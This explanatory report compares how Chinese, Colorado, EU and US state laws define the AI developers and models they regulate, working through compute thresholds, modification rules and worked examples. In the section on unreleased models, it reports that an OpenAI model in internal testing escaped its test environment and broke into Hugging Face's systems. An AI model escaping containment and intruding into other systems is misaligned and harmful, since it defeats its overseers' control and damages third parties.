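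App stores must verify compliance before they list a service, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Huawei's store has added a special review of filings, the regulator reported in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a statement on the state news agency's website, 新华网.

According to the same statement, the CAC began a campaign in April 2026 against several kinds of violation, including failure to file or register. By July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. That total also includes products with weak content filters or unlabelled AI content, and the CAC has not said how many had only failed to file. Chambers expects the CAC to take down unfiled services mainly when they have many users or produce illegal content.

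### Colorado's two acts

American states that regulate AI by product have mostly focused on discrimination. Colorado's first AI act, signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring. It defined a developer as a firm doing business in the state that built an AI system or deliberately made a substantial change to one. A change was substantial if it created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination. MultiState notes that bills in other states also covered firms that modify systems. California's law on disclosing training data, AB 2013, also covers such firms and counts further training as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a generative system works.

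The 2024 act never took effect. Many technology companies warned that it would drive business out of the state, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a note by the law firm Taft. The AI company xAI challenged the act in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

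The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology". This means any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about a person. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a simple formula can qualify. The act covers the technology only when it "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. To meet that test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

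A firm is a developer under the new act if it builds, sells or licenses such a tool, makes a component meant for one, or deliberately changes other software so that it becomes one. Developers must tell deployers what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it is known to fail and how to monitor it. Legislators responded to complaints about cost mostly by making these duties lighter than those in the 2024 act, but Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that the law still applies broadly.

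### One hiring tool under both acts

Suppose four firms do business in Colorado. A laboratory sells access to a general-purpose model. A software company trains the model further on old job applications and builds a tool that scores applicants. A payroll company sells the tool under its own brand, and a bank uses the scores to decide whom to interview.

| Firm | Developer under the 2024 act? | Developer under the 2026 act? |
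|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Yes, because it built an AI system, though the main duties applied only to high-risk ones | Only if it meant or marketed the model for tools like this and knows that this one uses it |
| Software company | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll company | No, if it only resells the tool | Yes, because it sells the tool |
| Bank | Only if it changed the tool and created a new risk of discrimination | No, if it keeps the tool to itself, but it has a deployer's duties |

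The payroll company's position changes most. Under the 2024 wording, it could put its name on the tool and leave the developer's duties to the software company. Under the new wording, it has to supply the documentation itself. This helps the bank, which may never deal with the software company.

The two acts also define a substantial modification differently. Suppose the payroll company retrains the tool on the bank's past hires, who were mostly men, and the tool begins to give women lower scores. Under the 2024 act, the retraining would have been a substantial modification because it created a risk of discrimination. Under the 2026 act, it would not be one, because a substantial modification has to change what the tool is for, and the tool still scores applicants. The payroll company is a developer anyway because it sells the tool, but a consultant who did the retraining for a fee might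 not be. But a firm that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants and sells it becomes a developer without training anything. The chatbot's original maker is then no longer responsible as a developer for that use.

In China, the tool would need no filing if only the bank's recruiters used it. If applicants chatted with it on the bank's website, someone would probably have to file the software company's version of the model, because registration is enough only for products that call a model that has already been filed.

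### Small models and ordinary software

A tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants may need almost no computing power, so a compute threshold would miss it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that laws on discrimination and misuse of data should be separate from laws on catastrophic risk, and should be based on how people use a system. Colorado's act also requires employers to tell applicants that they use a screening tool, and to explain the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting someone. The rejected applicant can then ask for the name of the tool and its developer.

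The disadvantage is that nearly all business software processes personal data and computes something. Colorado's legislators dealt with this by exempting calculators, databases, spam filters and spell-checkers. They also exempted spreadsheets, provided that a human analyses the results and the spreadsheet uses no machine learning. A firm that makes a component does not count as a developer if someone else builds the component into a hiring tool without the firm's knowledge.

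Lists like this help makers of familiar products, but they become outdated. Many spreadsheets now include AI features, so the exception depends on whether an employer used those features. The material influence requirement will probably protect more firms, because it excludes software that merely schedules interviews or passes applications to the right department. The attorney general can issue rules and examples to clarify the requirement. China has not tried to exclude ordinary firms in the same way, but under its registration system, a retailer that adds a chatbot by calling a filed model doesn't have to assess the model's security again.

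### Redescribing the product

When duties depend on what a product is for, sellers have a reason to describe their products in ways that avoid those duties. Colorado's AI act excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content if they are not advertised, contracted, configured or intended for important decisions about people, and if an acceptable use policy forbids using them that way. The seller of a general chatbot can write such a policy with little work.

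To prevent abuse, the act lists more kinds of evidence than advertising. If the seller's engineers set up the chatbot to rank applicants for a customer, the product is "configured" for that purpose regardless of how it is advertised. The case is harder when the seller does none of this but learns that customers are ranking applicants anyway. Under the act, a developer that becomes aware of such decisions has to provide documentation only if the use is consistent with what it intended and contracted for. A seller whose contract forbids the use could argue that it owes nothing, even if it knows that customers ignore the ban. The customer would still have a deployer's duties and could be liable for discrimination, but it would not have the seller's documentation.

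A seller could also claim that its tool only summarises applications for a human reader. Summaries are exempt if they contain no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The exemption covers a summary that just lists an applicant's past jobs. If the summary adds that the applicant "lacks leadership experience", it contains an inference, which may materially influence the decision if a recruiter with 400 applications reads only the summary.

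Sellers in these grey areas risk little by underclaiming. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the firm gets 60 days to fix it before any lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the act's first financial year, so officials are unlikely to inspect many products on their own initiative. They will depend on complaints from applicants and deployers.

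Chinese firms have a different reason to redescribe a product, because registration is easier than filing. A firm that has further trained a filed model could claim that its product only calls that model. Registrations are growing faster than filings, which may reflect such claims, but the same growth would be expected if most new apps really do use another firm's model.

### Models that stay inside the company

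China and Colorado exempt firms that build a model and don't provide it to others. But Colorado still treats a firm that screens applicants with its own tool as a deployer. If Firm C, the retailer with a large model, used that model to choose shop staff, it would have to notify applicants and, where commercially reasonable, allow human review of rejections.

These duties protect people affected by a decision, and many uses inside a company involve no such decision. Firm C could run its warehouses with the model and have no duties under either law. Firm A, the laboratory, could use its most capable model for months to write code and design its successor before it had to file anything in China or document anything in Colorado. California, New York and Illinois have written separate laws for developers like Firm A, based on training compute and revenue.

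## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. A company that supplies such a model in the EU must document it, inform the firms that build products on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Training compute is the main criterion for both levels.

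The Act sets only the upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the law, and it will follow its guidelines in doing so.

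### What makes a model general-purpose

Under the Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality". The Commission decided it could not list the tasks such a model must be able to do, so it adopted a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives several examples of models that use a lot of compute but are too specialised to qualify.

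| Model | Training compute | General-purpose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably | Passes both parts of the rule |
| Language model that can do only a few things | 10²² FLOP | No | Too little compute, and too narrow |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Passes both parts, but does one job |
| Model that only makes music, with sung lyrics | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Passes both parts, but does one job |
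| Model that only plays chess or forecasts weather | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Generates no language, images or video |

A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, so a firm cannot rely on training compute alone to conclude that its model is not general-purpose.

The threshold is based on a statement in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size. It preferred compute to parameter count because compute also reflects the amount of training data. One of the eight models has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it was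 trained on less than a tenth as much text.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent what the Act was meant to cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

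### Models with systemic risk

The Act's upper level, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing such models.

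A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. In the notification, the provider gives that figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how it arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, including after release. If it trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve the model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the provider has to notify the Commission.

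Providers can try to rebut the presumption when they notify. They can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises them to add details such as the model's design and training data. Providers can also argue that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk for some other reason, but safeguards do not count, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has the risks they are meant to control.

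The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

Firm C, the retailer, might have a case. Its model scores below the leaders on cyber tests, and a model can drop out of the "most advanced" group as others improve. However, the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and C's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 20 times the threshold. C would probably need weak results in many areas besides cyber.

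The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from Firm D, the small laboratory with near-leading cyber scores, is an obvious candidate. Firm D's extra duties would start when the Commission notified it, and it could ask for a reassessment after six months.

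If a provider passes 10²⁵ FLOP without notifying the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, even if the designation comes later.

According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it can also add benchmarks. In late July 2026 the compute threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP.

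### Who the provider is

A company is a model's provider if it develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If a contractor trains a model for a bank and the bank markets it, the bank is the provider. If a laboratory uploads a model to a website run by another company, the laboratory is the provider, not the website's operator. A company can be a provider even if it is based outside the EU or offers the model for free.

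Selling access to a model, offering it for download and building it into an app all count as placing it on the market. The Commission also counts internal use if the model runs processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affects people's rights in the EU. This goes further than the Chinese and Colorado rules, which would put no duties on Firm C for running its warehouses with its own model. In the EU, C would probably be a provider if its deliveries to customers depended on the model. C could argue that the model is not essential because its warehouses would work without it.

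The rules are less clear for unreleased models, because the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model still in internal testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhang argues that whether the Act's duties applied to such a model is open to interpretation.

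The guidelines close part of the gap. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run and expects providers to assess risks throughout, including before release. A developer that plans to sell a model would find it hard to argue that its duties begin only at release. A developer that never meant to release its model has a better argument, and may be using that model to build the next one.

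Companies outside the EU can also pass the role of provider to another firm. Suppose an American laboratory licenses a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The laboratory is the model's provider even if it has never dealt with a European customer. But if its licence clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider instead. It would then have to document training that it did not carry out and, if the model had systemic risk, assess that risk too. The rule ensures that someone is responsible for every model in the EU, but the responsible firm may not be the one that knows most about the model.

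### Free and open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The Commission reasons that publishing a model already reveals a good deal about it. Publication may not reveal the training data, however, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

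An open-weight model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemptions only if the provider publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information, and the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence fails this test if it permits only research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

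The provider must not charge for the model either, and the Commission defines charging broadly. A model does not count as free if it is available only on the provider's own website, next to paid advertisements. In most cases, it also does not count as free if users must hand over personal data to get it. The provider may still sell optional support.

The exemption ends at the upper level, because a highly capable model is no less dangerous when anyone can download it. If Firm D used a suitable licence, it would have only the two copyright-related duties. If it were then designated, it would also have all the other duties, including those for systemic risk.

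### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Here too the Commission uses compute as a rule of thumb, and presumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is:

(3 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

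A modifier that uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays outside, and one that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a firm that modifies a model cannot be expected to know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. This substitution can change whether the same modification exceeds the limit.

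| Modifier | Compute it adds | Limit if the original's compute is known | Limit if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modifier in the example | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵: not a provider | 3.3 × 10²⁴: provider |
| Second modifier in the example | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵: provider | 3.3 × 10²⁴: provider |
| Firm B, the start-up | 5 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴: not a provider | 3.3 × 10²²: provider |

Firm B therefore has good reason to find out how much compute was used to train the open-weight model it adapted. If the model's developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, B can calculate the compute with the usual formula. But the developer has no similar reason to help, and B could count as a provider if the developer doesn't disclose this information.

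The draft was stricter with modifiers of the largest models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft set a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have covered the first modifier in the table regardless of what that modifier knew. The Commission changed to a relative limit because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter on the same modification when the model was larger.

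A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic risk, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of so much further training.

The Commission does not explain how to treat successive modifications. For example, three firms could modify the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP one after another, each measuring its share against the version it received.

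| Firm | Compute in the version it received | Its limit | Compute it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Second | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Third | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Together the firms add 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the original developer used, yet none becomes a provider. If each firm had to measure its added compute against the original model's instead, the second and third firms would exceed the limit.

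A single firm could try something similar by splitting one large modification into several small ones, but this would be risky. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could add the pieces together and apply the underlying test of whether the change is significant. It would have a weaker case against three unrelated firms that each made a modest change.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and says the rule is mainly meant for the future. Cursor says its Composer 2 used three times the compute of its base model, which suggests that at least some firms already pass the threshold. The rule remains weak against changes that use little compute but matter a great deal, such as removing a model's safety training. The Commission would have to rely on the underlying test to call a firm that did this a provider.

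### Which operations count

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to adjusting the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it generally adds up all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative compute total includes the operations another model performs to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it starts from another model's parameters, or merges several models, it has to include the compute that went into those models. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers.

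When developers distill a stronger model, they can also leave out the compute used to train that model. The guidelines list this compute among the exclusions, although Technology's Legal Edge described it as included. A company like Firm D can thus distill a model trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below that threshold itself, as long as the compute it uses for its own training and for generating private examples totals less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

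The guidelines also exclude compute used to generate synthetic training data that is publicly accessible. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate data for it. If the data stays private, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. As the guidelines are worded, the developer could publish the data and reduce the total to 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, without changing the model. The Commission excludes public data because developers may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet, but that reason does not apply to a company that generated the data itself.

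Providers may estimate compute from the model's size and data or from the chips they used. One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second running at half that speed:

(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 50% ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, so the image model could be on either side of the 10²³ threshold. At the upper threshold, a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. Few models will be that close to a threshold, but a developer can deliberately train one that is to avoid the duties.

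Providers have to record their method and assumptions, which officials can then check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation also covers computing resources and energy use. An official could compare the declared compute with the declared energy use. But both figures come from the developer, and an ordinary open-source provider does not have to prepare this documentation.

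### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office can demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

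Turnover here means the whole company's turnover, so Firm C could be fined up to $3 billion, three times what it earns from AI. For Firm D, 3% of turnover is $1.5 million, so the limit of €15 million applies instead, roughly a third of its revenue.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the "most advanced" models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models, and how much access they give outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies.

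The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Anyone can see when a summary is missing, but a missing notification is much harder to notice because providers send notifications privately.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. No official list seems to have appeared yet, and the Commission has said little publicly about notifications, rebuttals or designations. It is therefore hard to know whether any provider has successfully argued that its model does not belong in the upper level, or whether the Commission has ever moved a model up from the lower one.

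The AI Office may not have the staff to look for many such models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission has set up tools for whistleblowers and for complaints by firms that build on a model, along with a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Even so, it faced criticism in the autumn over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

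The AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the article that contains the 10²⁵ threshold. The 10²³ figure and the one-third rule come from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can revise them by issuing new guidelines.

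### Looking for something better than compute

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and has kept the option of using other measures. The Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. When the Commission drafted its guidelines in April 2025, it considered benchmarks too immature to classify general-purpose models. The final guidelines say that the Commission may take benchmarks into account later.

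The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, gathered experts to work on the problem between September 2024 and June 2025, and published six of their reports in October 2025 (JRC 2025). They include the study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues, a framework for deciding which models are general-purpose, and another for classifying modified models. The experts' work informed the guidelines, which still kept compute as the starting point because developers can calculate it fairly easily.

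Progress on the upper level has been slow. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission, in an internal document from February, gave low priority to new rules on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model under the existing annex, but it would have to justify each designation separately. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP also has no published score it can use to predict when to expect a designation.

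## Compute and revenue thresholds in American law

The usual American threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ FLOP, comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on powerful general-purpose models, described partly by their dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order directed the Department of Commerce to write exact technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

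President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after California legislators had copied its placeholder threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees no strong technical basis for the threshold. No model on the market in 2023 had used that much compute, so the threshold affected only future models.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, set a minimum training cost of $100 million for covered models. Under its final version, a firm that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) would have created a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

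### California's definitions

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law includes four definitions, each narrower than the one before.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | A model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
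| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year |

A weather model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would not be a frontier model, because it is not a foundation model. A company that trains a foundation model and intends to use enough compute becomes a frontier developer as soon as training starts. Firm A, the laboratory, therefore has duties in California before it releases anything.

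The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. Firm C, the retailer, is a large frontier developer because it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has $100 billion in sales.

C could not avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI team into a subsidiary with no sales, because the act adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, those it controls, and those with the same controlling owner. An investor with a large stake but no control is not an affiliate. But the act has no explicit rule that affiliates must add up their compute. If two subsidiaries each used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train part of one model, each could argue that it had not used enough to be a frontier developer. The state could answer that the parent company had initiated the training of the whole model.

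The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not count as "large" until 2028.

### Duties at each level

Most of the act's duties concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

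| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Using a model internally | No separate duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
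| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No extra duty |
| Employees | Do not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines under the act | None | Up to $1 million for each violation |

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Staff could still sue the company for retaliating against them. Large developers can be fined, but the fines are low by European standards. One violation could cost Firm C at most 0.001% of its annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act.

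An earlier version of the bill would have treated that $400 million company as large. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

### Firms that modify another company's model

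Under SB 53, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it therefore passes the threshold.

It is less clear what happens when the second firm is not the one that trained the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 5 × 10²⁵:

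(6 × 10²⁵) + (5 × 10²⁵) = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If one company trains a model and a second trains it further, their combined compute can exceed 10²⁶ operations and make the result a frontier model under California law, even if neither company used that much by itself. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute, so on the most natural reading the model would have no frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would become a provider if it added more than a third of the original compute.

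A court could instead count the original compute as the modifier's own, since the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the rule for adding up training runs. Anyone who spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model would then become a frontier developer and have to publish a report before sharing the result. California's legislators probably did not intend this. But if only the modifier's own compute counts, a firm that uses little compute to strip the safety training from a frontier model has no duties under SB 53. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not have covered that firm either, although it would have covered modifiers using 30% of the compute that SB 53 seems to require.

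### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed in scope from California's SB 53 because it applied a $100 million minimum to the cost of training compute and covered distilled models. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's language.

Removing the cost floor makes the law broader over time, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP costs exactly $100 million today. If the price halves, a developer needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the floor, so a law that requires both the compute threshold and the cost floor would leave out more models each year. Removing the clause on distillation makes the law narrower immediately. The original RAISE Act might have covered Firm D, which used distillation to reach near-leading cyber scores with 8 × 10²⁴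 FLOP, but none of the three state laws now covers it.

Common wording lets a developer do one calculation for three states, and guidance or court decisions in one state help explain the law in the others. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls harmonising the state rules an immediate priority until Congress acts. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint goes further, proposing to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

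The drawback is that all three states now have the same gap in their laws. Sexton notes that California and New York also lack the EU's explicit power to designate a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities. California's legislators knew about the gap and wrote in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

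The state laws differ in some ways. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours under RAISE and usually 15 days in California.

### Covered firms and undeclared ones

SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Several of them had safety frameworks before the law required them. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it pointed to its own policy and to similar ones at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta and xAI also published frameworks that year. For these companies, the law mainly made a voluntary promise enforceable.

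It is harder to list the firms that should have published a framework and have not. In May 2026 Sexton counted seven companies with frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek). But Sexton used "frontier" to mean state of the art, and a company on that list would not need a framework under SB 53 if it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP or had less than $500 million in revenue. The act creates no register of frontier developers, and a company does not have to tell the state when it becomes one. If a company has published nothing, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt, which is the same "null compliance" problem they faced under New York's earlier AI policy.

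A regulator looking for an undeclared developer could start with revenue, which is easy to find out for public companies. Compute is much harder to find out. SB 53 and RAISE place duties only on developers. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on cloud companies and auditors, and a company in either group could have revealed a large training run.

Employees may be the best remaining source of information. SB 53 protects staff who report violations to the attorney general, but only those whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents. A company that ignores the act may have no such staff, so its engineers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, though by then the harm may already have happened.

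In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. *Trust but Verify* treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's most important early decisions, and says the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so the report reflects the views of people close to both the companies and the government.

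So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives officials no power to inspect a model or demand a company's compute records, although the attorney general could seek evidence in a lawsuit. Officials who doubt a published risk assessment can question it, but they have no document to question if a company wrongly decides it is below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Who can change the thresholds

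California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the review responds to "scope creep", since more models could pass a fixed threshold as computing improves and investment grows.

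The department can only recommend changes to the definition of a developer. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust it by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Assembly's analysis. Other laws and proposals give officials more freedom.

| Law or proposal | Who reviews the thresholds | Who can change them |
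|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce |
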